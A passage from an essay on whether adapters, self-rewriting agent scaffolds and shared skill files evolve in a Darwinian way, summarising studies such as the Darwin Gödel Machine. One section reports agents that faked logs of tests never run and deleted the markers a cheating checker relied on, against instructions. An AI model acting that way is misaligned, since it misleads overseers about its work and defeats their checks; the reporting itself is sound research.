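A merged adapter or model has two or more parents. One method goes through the matrices that the adapters change and takes each matrix's correction whole from one parent or the other, much as a parent passes on one of its two copies of each gene. Another method averages the parents' numbers, which blends their corrections.

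Averaging can go wrong even when the parents agree. Suppose B and A are single numbers. One parent has B = 2 and A = 3, and the other has B = −2 and A = −3. Both make a correction of 6, but the averages of B and A are both zero, so the child makes no correction at all. In general, averaging the thin matrices separately gives

¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁),

and the last two terms come from neither parent. Averaging the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ avoids the problem but can double the rank, so the child is a larger file unless someone compresses it. Two adapters that descend from the same earlier adapter are less likely to clash, because they started with the same B and A.

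Stacking means running several adapters at once. With two adapters, the model computes Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x. People who generate images often stack adapters, for example one for a character and one for a drawing style. Stacking creates no new file, so it isn't reproduction. Stacked adapters are more like the ants and the acacia tree, which work together but reproduce separately.

Developers can also add BA to W permanently and publish the result as a full model. Every copy and fine-tune of that model then inherits the adapter's traits, as humans now inherit genes from some ancient retroviruses. Some of the full fine-tunes on Hugging Face may therefore have begun as adapters.

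### Why an adapter needs its own base model

An adapter is a set of corrections to one particular set of weights. It usually won't load on a model whose matrices are a different size. It will load on a separately trained model of the same size, but the weights it corrects there have different functions. Merging has a similar limit. Liu and colleagues explain that models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to stay close enough that a mixture of two good ones is also good. This isn't assured for models with different origins.

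This makes adapters easy to misuse. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports a check of 80 adapters drawn at random from searches for particular base models. Only six were judged usable on the base model searched for. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% had been made for a different base, and another 18% had corrections so close to zero that they did almost nothing. Many of the mismatched adapters would work well on the right model.

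*Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) counts 874 adapters in a commercial image service. Of these, 786 ran on no more than two base models. Five ran on 18 or more, but those models may have been closely related, since many image models are fine-tunes of the same few originals.

Prompts often keep part of their benefit when moved to a different model, but a new base model normally requires training a new adapter. *ORAL* (2025) describes a separate AI model that avoids this by generating adapters for updated versions of a base model, as long as the architecture stays the same. The generated adapters raised accuracy on school maths problems by 30%.

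Adapters do benefit from hosts that can last a long time. Nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and its 8-billion-weight version was still one of the widely used base models in Kliukovkin's census more than two years later.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) conducted the largest study of descent among public models, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. They collected records of 1.86 million models and used uploaders' tags to link each one to its parent. The tags distinguish four kinds of descendant: full fine-tunes, adapters, merges, and quantized models, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory.

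One family tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models. Granite had 18 children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, but the tree reached five generations. Some other trees contain lines of nearly 40 generations, many more than any frontier model has had.

To compare related models, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata as its DNA. Metadata is the text that describes a model on the site, such as its licence, languages and task. Their main similarity measure counts the terms that two descriptions share, giving more weight to rare terms. They analysed only full fine-tunes, partly because leaving out merges gives every model a single parent.

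Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs, so fine-tunes meet Lewontin's condition of heredity, at least for the traits in their descriptions. Surprisingly, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

Random copying errors would instead make siblings less alike than parent and child. Suppose each trait has a 20% chance of changing in each child. A child then matches its parent on 80% of traits. Two siblings match on the 64% of traits that changed in neither, plus at most 4% that changed in the same way in both. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if some traits change in the same way in more than half of the children.

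Fine-tuning could do this by pushing all of a model's children in the same direction, which is how Laufer and colleagues interpret it. But part of the effect may come from labelling. Training software often writes descriptions automatically, and siblings share a tag naming their parent, which the parent lacks. The study didn't compare weights, so it can't show whether siblings also behave alike.

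Several traits changed in a consistent direction from parent to child:

- About 15% of the recorded parent-child pairs had different licences. The usual change was from a restrictive licence, such as those of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to a more open one, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms.
- Children listed fewer languages than their parents, and the languages shifted towards English.
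- The stated task changed in 23% of cases, typically from basic processing of text towards generating or classifying it.
- Documentation shrank to about half its length, and about 30% of the derived models' pages included a phrase such as "automatically generated".

Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressure from the market and developers' habits. In the Price equation, though, such changes count as transmission. Selection would show up if, for example, models with open licences had more fine-tunes than models with restrictive ones.

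### Many adapters, few descendants

Laufer and colleagues also left adapters out of the comparison of relatives because adapters are far less likely than fine-tunes to have offspring. Even fine-tunes have few. The study found 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tune and 40,922 chains of three generations, so a fine-tune had about 0.2 fine-tunes of its own on average, though some were too new to have had any.

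Kliukovkin found 8,530 repositories tagged as adapters of seven base models, and cites an earlier snapshot with 156,438 adapter repositories in total. The number of independent adapters is smaller, because ten authors uploaded 32% of the adapters Kliukovkin examined, and some are successive saves from a single training run.

Use is concentrated on a few adapters. In the month before the census, the top 1% of adapters received 30% of downloads and the top 10% received 51%. In the earlier snapshot, the top 10% had 94.2%, but the two samples differ too much to show a trend. One company that ran more than a thousand adapters on a single model found that five handled over 70% of requests.

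None of these studies counts the adapters that nobody has reused. The closest figure, from *PTMPicker* (2025), is for models of all kinds. About a third of the documented models on Hugging Face (87,022 of 253,561) had no downloads in the previous month. A download doesn't show that someone built on a model, so the share that nobody has built on must be higher.

Such unequal success could be strong selection if the most popular models were also the best. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested whether they were by running more than 2,000 models from four families on the same questions. In every family they found obscure models that beat the popular ones. The best Llama fine-tune scored 96.0% on school maths problems, while the best popular one scored 83.2%. In the Mistral family the corresponding scores were 80.7% and 40.6%.

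More than 90% of these "hidden gems" had no documentation of the skill they were good at. Users had no practical way to find them, and most chose the official version. A public model's success therefore depends heavily on its visibility and its maker's name. Kahana and colleagues studied models in general, but adapters probably have the same problem, since their descriptions are often just as sparse.

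### Merging strangers' adapters

Merging might let a useful adapter contribute to a child even if nobody used that adapter alone. Liu and colleagues tried this with 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1. For each of the 62 tasks, they used the same 100 examples to choose adapters, decide how much weight to give each one, and train a new adapter for comparison.

| What was added to the base model | Average accuracy |
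|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% |
| Plain average of 30 random public adapters | 49.6% |
| 30 public adapters, chosen and weighted for the task | 65.2% |
| A new adapter trained on the 100 examples | 65.7% |
| The new adapter and 30 chosen public adapters | 67.5% |
| The new adapter and 30 adapters filled with random numbers | 67.2% |

A careful merge of public adapters did about as well as training a new one. Merging the public adapters with the new one did slightly better, but using adapters filled with random numbers instead of the public ones gave almost the same improvement. Liu and colleagues think the extra adapters mainly keep the new one from fitting its 100 training examples too closely. If so, the merged adapter inherited almost nothing useful from the public ones.

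Merging worked better when the parent adapters were relevant to the task. When Liu and colleagues merged adapters they had trained on the other 61 tasks, the results were clearly better than with public ones. The advantage shrank as they removed the most relevant adapters, and eventually the rest did no better than random numbers. Recombination can therefore pass on useful traits, but most of the public adapters seem to have had few that helped on these tasks.

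### Breeding adapters on purpose

Creus Castanyer and colleagues bred adapters on one fixed programming model, using four "teachers" and four "students". A teacher wrote short programming puzzles, a student tried to solve them, and a computer checked the answers by running the code. If a share ρ of the student's attempts succeeded, the teacher's reward was 1 − ρ. If none succeeded, the reward was zero, so teachers received no reward for impossible puzzles.

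Every 10 training steps, the system replaced the weakest teacher and the weakest student with children of the strongest. It made the children in seconds by adding noise to one parent or combining two. A child usually needed 10 to 20 more training steps to perform as well as its parents. When two parents had trained on different kinds of puzzle, the child kept both skills.

After 200 steps, the eight adapters averaged 27.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems. A single adapter that set and solved its own puzzles scored 17.3%. On seven mathematics tests, which the training had not covered, the eight adapters averaged 38.2% and the single adapter averaged 34.1%. The eight adapters took 80 hours to train and the single adapter took 61 hours on the same eight chips.

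Selection may explain little of this success. One teacher and one student, with no replacement of weak performers, beat the single adapter on most tests. The single adapter had drifted towards puzzles it could easily solve, such as a program that multiplies a number by three. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the teacher and student roles mattered most, and that new abilities came from gradient training rather than from mutation or merging.

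*Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (Kumaresan, May 2026) measured the contribution of selection more directly. Kumaresan put 16 adapters on a small language model, with a router that chose four of them for each piece of text. The evolutionary part removed the worst adapters, replaced them with mutated copies of the best, and blended some of each removed adapter into its nearest neighbour. Kumaresan calls the blending inheritance, though biologists would call it horizontal transfer.

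Kumaresan compared five versions of the system, with three runs of each. The full system did slightly better than the version without evolution, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The whole improvement came from a new router, which cut perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, by about 4%. The old router had used the same four of the sixteen adapters for every subject. The new one scored each adapter separately and guaranteed it a minimum level of use.

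Death, inheritance and mutation together made perplexity about 3% worse. It isn't clear which step was responsible, because three runs without the blending step gave inconsistent results and Kumaresan didn't test death and mutation separately. Perhaps ordinary training was already improving every adapter, so replacing one threw away some of its progress.

In a much simpler artificial task, evolutionary search did help when each adapter already specialised in the right subject. An evolving router closed 56% of the gap between random and perfect choices, while ordinary training closed 0.2%. Ordinary training gives the router no information about adapters it doesn't pick, whereas evolution can try different choices and keep the good ones. When the adapters also had to learn, evolution barely helped or made results worse.

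This fits with evolutionary model merging, developed by Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI, which searches for good ways to combine trained models. Kumaresan attributes its gains to better ways of combining the parts rather than to births and deaths during training. Evolution seems most useful for sorting and combining finished components, and gradient training for making them.

### How Darwinian adapters are

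The adapter file format suits evolution well. A copied adapter is identical to the original, and one trained a little further probably stays close to it, though merging can lose a good deal of the original. Variation is plentiful because a typical adapter contains tens of millions of adjustable numbers.

Small changes also tend to have small effects. The mutated children in *PopuLoRA*, for example, recovered quickly. A mutation can make an adapter worse at its task without stopping anyone from copying it, because an adapter, unlike the tiny networks in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, doesn't have to write its own copying program.

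Public adapters are nevertheless a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. Most probably have no parent adapter and no descendants, and the popular ones aren't reliably the best. Adapters for different base models also compete only weakly, since users can't switch between them without changing models. Turnover could be fast, but that makes little difference when few adapters leave descendants.

Adapters in a breeding program come closer to the paradigm case, because the better ones get more offspring, which inherit their abilities. But the two experiments give little evidence that selection produced the gains, whereas PromptQuine's random deletions gave good evidence that it did for prompts.

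Full fine-tunes of open models meet the most basic requirement for Darwinian evolution better than public adapters do, since they have more offspring and some belong to long lineages. They are about a hundred times larger than a typical adapter, so a smaller file doesn't always make a better Darwinian population. Fine-tunes run without a separate base model, and anyone can train them further with standard tools, which may matter more to the people who build on them than download size.

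## Agent scaffolds that agents rewrite

An agent scaffold, unlike a LoRA adapter, is ordinary code and text. A programmer can change any line of it, and so can a model that writes code well enough. Some agents now edit the scaffolds they run on.

### What a scaffold adds to a model

A language model only turns text into more text. The scaffold's main loop sends it a task, carries out any action specified in the reply, and sends back the result, repeating this until the task is done. Tool definitions list the available actions, and each action has code that carries it out. Memory rules determine which parts of the earlier steps are included in the model's input, and instructions describe how to approach the task.

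Small changes to these parts can greatly affect how well an agent works. Suppose a scaffold's editing tool can only replace a whole file. To fix one line, the model has to rewrite the entire file, and any slip can introduce a new bug. A better tool lets the model give the old line and its replacement, and makes the change only if the old line occurs exactly once in the file. The same model then has fewer chances to make a mistake.

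### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a simple coding agent, which had the whole-file tool, and let it rewrite its own scaffold. The better tool first appeared in one of its descendants, agent 24, and many later agents built on it.

The name refers to the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed as a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a real AI agent, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

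Each cycle begins with a choice of parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))).

Here α is the share of test tasks that the agent solves and n is the number of working children it has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has one working child has a weight of 0.25. A childless agent that solves 40% has about the same weight, 0.27. A childless agent that solves 20% has a weight of only 0.05, so weak agents seldom reproduce, but they always have some chance of doing so.

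Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's record of a failed task and writes a request for one general improvement. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. It then tests the most promising agents on another 140.

Every child agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive permanently, whatever its score. Selection therefore acts only through how many offspring each agent has.

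Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks, producing one new agent per cycle. Because the family tree branches, each run spans fewer than 80 generations. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems reported in Python projects, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. The table shows how the full system and three weaker versions scored on the tasks used during the runs.

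| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | SWE-bench children that could still edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| The starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |

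On the whole Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%.

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress. Each agent had only one successor, so after a bad edit, every later agent had to start from the damaged version. Always choosing the best agent as the parent also did worse than the full system. The agent that finally scored highest on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, and a stricter selection rule might have ended that line.

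When the starting agent made all the edits, children still inherited their parents' improvements but couldn't use them to write the next change. In the full system, an agent that becomes better at programming also becomes better at producing working children. Evolved mutation prompts had a similar role in *Promptbreeder*. Cells contain their own copying machinery, so a scaffold that edits itself is a little more cell-like than a prompt, though it still relies on a host model for its reasoning.

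One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 per new agent. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so most of the money probably went to testing. The run cost roughly a thousand times as much as a GEPA run, but only about 1/9,000 as much as a $200 million training run.

### An agent that removed the evidence

Selection favours whatever raises the score, including cheating. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, describes an agent that wrote a fake log of tests it had never run. The log then became part of the agent's context, and the agent went on as if its code had passed them.

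Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents without this fault in a separate run of 150 cycles. The scaffold put special markers around real tool use, and a checker looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model was imitating a tool. Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 without gaming the check. Agent 114 got a perfect score after only two changes. It deleted the code that produced the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the checker had nothing to find.

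Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and found that the agents cheated more often when they could see it. They caught agent 114 by reading the archive's record of changes. A child of that agent would have inherited the deletion along with any real improvements.

### Revising one agent

A scaffold can also change while its agent is working. In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini models play Pokémon games, starting with little more than the screen, a text map and the buttons. At regular intervals, the same model acted as a "refiner". It read the recent play, looked for failures such as walking in circles, and rewrote four parts of the scaffold: the system prompt, the memory, the skills (reusable routines) and the sub-agents (helpers for jobs such as battles). The game then continued from the same point.

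With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the self-revising agent reached all 31 milestones in Pokémon Emerald at a median cost of $130. A plain scaffold reached 98% of them for $215. Flash-Lite, the weakest model, reached 20% of milestones with the plain scaffold but 13% or less with self-revision.

This is more like learning than evolution. The refiner replaces the old scaffold, so the old and new versions never compete. In the Price equation, all of the improvement comes from the transmission term. Some sorting happens inside the scaffold, since the agent wrote many skills it never used and kept repairing a few it relied on. But a repaired skill also replaces its predecessor instead of competing with it.

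When a single agent makes a mistake, there are also no other variants to carry on. In an earlier Pokémon run by the same team, an agent deleted a working menu tool to make room for a new one, then called the new tool in the wrong format. It sent the same faulty command 842 times and was stuck for about three and a half hours, looking for a destination that wasn't on the menu.

*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a safer form of revision, in which a new version replaces the current one only if it does better on current tasks and keeps old abilities. This adds a choice between parent and child, but still only one version survives at a time.

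Reproduction begins when someone loads a finished scaffold into a new game. Karten and colleagues took scaffolds from successful runs and loaded each into several new games. In Pokémon Emerald, nearly all the skills, sub-agents and memories that the new agents used were inherited. In Pokémon Red, agents that kept revising their scaffolds made only 6% of their sub-agent calls to inherited sub-agents. It isn't clear whether inheritance helped in Red. The paper's main text reports faster progress at every milestone than starting from scratch, but an appendix reports that these agents fell behind.

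These new games had heredity and variation. They also had one round of selection, because their parents were successful runs, but nobody used the offspring as parents for another generation. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, cite Continual Harness as a reason to ask of an AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" Continual Harness can, but only if a person or program copies its scaffold into further runs.

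Revision can still be very useful. Karten's follow-up, also titled *Continual Harness*, tested the system on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the agent has to discover. The system scored 20.54% for $774, and 62% of its actions came from skills it had saved. Hermes, another scaffold using the same model, scored 8.25% for $5,674. It kept writing similar code from scratch and rarely saved any.

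### Stronger successors and a harder test

Later systems have kept the archive and changed how they choose parents or write edits. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by all its descendants. This could favour an agent that scores poorly itself but tends to produce good descendants.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added two kinds of edit. In one, an agent compares its own attempts at several tasks and looks for a recurring weakness. In the other, it studies how an agent from a different lineage handled the same task, then adapts the useful behaviour to its own code. The second is horizontal transfer, although the agent writes its own version of the trait instead of copying the other agent's code.

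Both machines were allowed 200 task attempts and 24 new agents, and used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the Huxley machine raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9% and the Mendel machine raised it to 93.2%. Without the transfer between lineages, the Mendel machine reached only 74.6%. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified was smaller, 78.3% against 73.3%, which is three tasks out of 60. Liu and colleagues did few repeat runs, so the exact margins are uncertain.

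Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether evolution improves scaffolds or just gives the model more attempts. They tested three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of software tasks. The original scaffold solved 67.6% of tasks on the first attempt, and the evolved one solved 69.7%. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts passed the tests, the original solved 82.0% and the evolved one solved 79.0%.

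They then evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best, and tested the winners on 34 new tasks. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution, so the changes had probably helped only with the tasks used to select them.

This is good evidence against one method, but that method produced a chain of just five scaffolds, each written after looking at the earlier ones, rather than a branching archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Terminal-Bench may also leave little room for improvement, because a shell tool and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve.

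Wang and colleagues found much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3. Letting the models revise their whole scaffolds raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3% to 77.5% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1% to 38.2%. But the agents revised their scaffolds separately for each game, so the improvement came from one agent adapting to its task and doesn't show that a population of scaffolds was evolving.

Other works report mixed results on whether an evolved scaffold also helps with new tasks:

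- *TransHarness* (2026) reports that a scaffold from Meta-Harness, another search method, did better on the tasks used to evolve it and worse on a different software benchmark.
- In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), four rounds of changes based on three tasks helped with related tasks but not with unrelated ones.
- *ModularRSI* (2026) evolved five parts of a scaffold separately and then combined them, and its gains of about 2% to 5% carried over to other kinds of task.

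The Mendel machine's improvements transferred well to two other benchmarks. Its Polyglot scaffold raised scores on them by 10.0 and 13.3 percentage points, while the Huxley machine's scaffold lowered the score on one by 3.4 points and raised it on the other by 1.6.

### What descendants inherit

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a child agent starts as an exact copy of its parent's code, including the loop, tools and instructions, and an edit then changes part of it. The host model's weights and the rule for choosing parents lie outside the scaffold, so they don't evolve. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a later version of the system in which agents can also change the procedure that writes new agents, and their descendants inherit those changes.

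Edits often break a scaffold. In the SWE-bench run, about 39 of the 80 children could no longer edit code, which made them sterile. In Hintze's first lineage of self-replicating models, every miscopied offspring was sterile. A model that understands the code can avoid many of the fatal changes that random edits would make.

Parts that work well separately may also clash. *HarnessCompass* (2026) found that edits to different components interfered with one another, so it improves each component separately and then reconciles the changes. Similarly, the value of a gene can depend on which other genes are present.

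Most of the improvements carried over when the host model changed, though their size varied widely. In the table, "before" is the starting scaffold on the new model and "after" is the evolved one.

| System and benchmark | Evolved with | Moved to | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Darwin, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
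| Darwin, Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Darwin, Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Mendel, SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Mendel, SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |

Zhang and colleagues take their results as evidence that the improvements are general. The SWE-bench results are convincing, but the gains of just over one point on Polyglot are too small to show much.

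A better editing tool should help almost any model that programs, whereas an adapter normally works only with its own base model. But a model has to be capable enough to use the scaffold it inherits. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026), a small model wrote scaffold changes about as useful as those of Claude Opus 4.6, but weak models gained little from updated scaffolds. They often failed to use the new parts or didn't follow them properly.

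### Rich variation in a small population

Scaffolds in an archive meet most of the Darwinian criteria well. Fidelity is high because unedited code is copied exactly. Variation is almost unlimited, since a scaffold can contain any tool or procedure that can be written in code. An agent's success depends mainly on its own traits because all agents face the same kind of test, though a score based on 60 tasks also reflects a good deal of luck.

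These scaffolds are expensive to evolve and break easily. The SWE-bench run produced a new agent about every four hours, which is much faster than companies release frontier models but slower than people edit image prompts. Only about 40 of the new agents could produce agents of their own. The fitness landscape is moderately continuous, since many small changes are useful but many others are fatal.

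Within a run, the Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore clearly a Darwinian population, and its improvements build on one another. It is probably a little further from the paradigm case than the best prompt optimizers, which can test many more variants for the same cost. A scaffold that one agent keeps revising is at most a marginal case, however much it improves.

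## Skill files, tool configurations and code shared in public

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one program picks every parent and scores every child. Nobody does this for the files on GitHub, where developers copy whatever looks useful from one another's projects, change it if they need to, and publish the result for others to copy. Public code should therefore be a good place to check whether small artifacts evolve without a breeder.

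### How the files reach a project

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a short description and instructions. Some skills also include scripts or reference documents. An agent first reads only the names and descriptions of its available skills. If a description seems to match the task, the agent loads the instructions, and it opens the other files only when the instructions refer to them.

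Developers find skills in other people's repositories or in registries, which are searchable public catalogues. They can install a skill from the registry skills.sh with a single command, or copy the skill's folder by hand. The copy becomes part of their project, and anyone working on the project can edit it. If the project is public, other people can copy the edited version.

An instruction file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, sits in a project's top folder and describes how to work on that project, such as which command runs the tests. Developers write it themselves or have a coding agent generate a first draft. Much of the file is specific to that project, so developers have little reason to copy someone else's whole file.

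Many of the outside programs listed in a tool configuration are servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The configuration usually contains a package name or web address instead of the server's code. If a publisher changes a remote server, every project that points to it gets the new behaviour without any change to its own settings.

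### Copied and edited skills

Anthropic published the skill format in October 2025. By July 2026, 282,200 public repositories contained 3.8 million SKILL.md files, 50.5% of which were exact copies of another file, according to *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026). *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reports a much lower rate for the index SkillsMP, where 0.52% of 1.43 million records were identical to another, perhaps because the index leaves out most duplicates.

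Many other skills are similar without being identical. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 137,470 skills and found that 66.8% closely resembled at least one other. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. Resemblance doesn't prove that one skill was copied from another, but in some pairs it almost certainly was. One author took a security-testing skill, moved its 26 blocks of code into separate files, and left the original author's name in the header. Another added one line to a 17,000-character skill for making animated pictures.

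Most copies start out almost exact. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, traced 2,462 skills in software projects back to skills.sh. Developers had altered 621 of them (25%) by the time they added them, often to fit the skill to their project. One developer, for example, replaced a programming library with the one the project already used. After being added, 53% of the copies never changed.

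People edit skills much less often when they copy a whole collection. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found only 1,126 adaptations of existing skills across 67,264 forks (personal copies of a repository) of six popular skill collections. A change to a skill's procedure often came with changes to its decision rules and restrictions, so small independent edits may not always work.

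Even so, the supply of variation is large because there are so many copies. Destefanis and colleagues counted 1.88 million different SKILL.md texts.

### Who copied from whom

Unlike most prompts, skill files have a dated record of descent, which Seddik (2026) reconstructed in *Skill Constellations* from the edit histories of the files in *GitSkills*. When a repository added ten or more skills at once, and an earlier repository already had at least half of the added skills that existed elsewhere, Seddik counted the earlier repository as the source. The resulting network covers 2.19 million instances of a repository acquiring a skill.

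One skill, "web-design-guidelines", had reached 972 repositories through 12 generations of copying by the time the format was about ten months old. A frontier developer takes years to make 12 major releases.

Individual links in the network are less reliable than its overall shape. In 1,534 cases, installation software had recorded where a skill came from, and Seddik's method identified the same source in only 26.7% of them. It usually identified a large catalogue that also held the skill. The network is therefore better evidence of where skills spread from than of who wrote them.

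Reproduction is very unequal. Most copies are never copied again, and a few repositories are the source of almost all the rest. Developers tend to copy whole catalogues or large bundles, and they prefer sources that others have already copied. In Seddik's model, a source with twice as many past copies is about three times as likely to be chosen next, other things being equal.

A poor skill in a popular catalogue therefore spreads along with the good ones. Biologists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a gene becomes common because it lies close to a useful gene on the same chromosome. A large number of copies is thus weak evidence of any one skill's quality.

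### Whether better skills spread further

Users may find it hard to tell which skills are better. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) cites three benchmarks. In one, carefully chosen skills raised the share of tasks that agents completed from 33.9% to 50.5%. In another, 92 of 98 skills had no significant effect, and in the third, adding skills made results slightly worse. If most skills make little measurable difference, people must be choosing them mainly for other reasons.

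There are hints in Seddik's data that a skill's traits affect its spread. Skills that include executable programs, approve their own use of tools or call for risky actions reached fewer repositories than chance would predict, 28.6% against 41.1%. This could be selection against risk, or popular catalogues may contain fewer such skills.

The other hint points the opposite way. When owners edited their copies, they added and removed abilities about equally often. But when they replaced a copy with another existing version, the replacement was more likely to run commands on the user's computer. In the Price equation, editing is transmission, and choosing between versions is closer to selection. But the versions that run commands may just be newer, and people may have chosen them for that reason.

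In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested whether seven features predict survival on ClawHub, the skill registry for an agent called OpenClaw. The features included downloads, stars, the number of versions and the presence of scripts. None reliably predicted which listings would still be there about three weeks later. Three weeks is a short time for selection to act, and the features didn't include how well a skill works.

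### Popularity and security flaws

Use of skills is concentrated, though less so than copying. On ClawHub, the top 10% of skills had 46.93% of downloads. The registry held 65,175 listings in June 2026, almost twice as many as three months earlier. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) reports 133,149 skills on skills.sh, of which 58,311 had at least ten downloads a week.

Nobody has a trustworthy figure for the share of skills with security flaws. Xiong and Zhang found references to privileged actions, such as running commands or using the network, in 85.06% of the ClawHub skills they could read, but useful skills often need to do these things. The registry's three automatic scanners disagreed about 38% of the skills that all three had checked. In a sample that people also reviewed, the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills the reviewers thought needed a closer look.

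Edits can introduce new risks. Wu and colleagues found that 18.6% of adapted skills had gained security-sensitive content, though this again indicates possible danger rather than actual flaws. Other skills are malicious from the start. Zhu and colleagues mention that attackers added more than 1,200 of them to OpenClaw in January 2026.

### Instruction files

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of them. The share is higher where developers are known to use coding agents. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 such repositories and found instruction files in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the less popular half. It also counted two other file formats.

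Developers do revise these files. Zarzycki found that 81.8% of projects had edited their instructions after creating them. Shanto and colleagues found that 40.4% of the files they analysed had only one recorded change, but they used a different sample and counted changes from records of proposed code contributions.

Few of the files descend from one another. Only 1.0% of projects had instructions that nearly duplicated another owner's, and 3.4% shared a paragraph word for word with at least two other owners. More of them started as a first draft that a coding tool generated automatically, and 15.8% of projects had recognisable traces of one. Like adapters trained separately on one base model, these files share a starting point but don't inherit from each other.

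Some projects have two instruction files, and these can come to differ. In Dawarich, a location-tracking program, AGENTS.md tells agents to check code formatting with a tool called Prettier, while CLAUDE.md names a different tool, Biome. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections and found that 16.1% gave different guidance.

Most projects keep the two files from diverging by having one point to the other, so there is only one text to edit. Of the 2,388 repositories with both files in Zarzycki's census, 1,722 did this.

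### Tool configurations

Tool configurations consist mostly of pointers to servers, and the main changes happen in those servers. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address between versions. In 370 cases, the address had moved to a different host while the server's name stayed the same.

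After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of the scanned servers had a serious security weakness, most often a network connection that didn't check who was using it. Popular servers were only slightly safer. Many servers also fall out of use. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of the projects in six marketplaces as low-value or abandoned.

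None of these studies tracks configuration files between projects, so there are no data on their descent. A settings file could have descendants if people copy and edit it, but a server that changes for all its users at once has only one line of versions.

### Copying code and depending on it

Programmers have long had the same two options. They can copy code into their own project, or they can list a package as a dependency and let a package manager download it.

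Installing a package by name puts a copy on the user's machine, but that copy doesn't start a new lineage because it doesn't vary independently. Ten thousand projects may use a package without anyone editing it, and the next update replaces their copies with the publisher's new version. Running copies of a frontier model don't start new lineages either.

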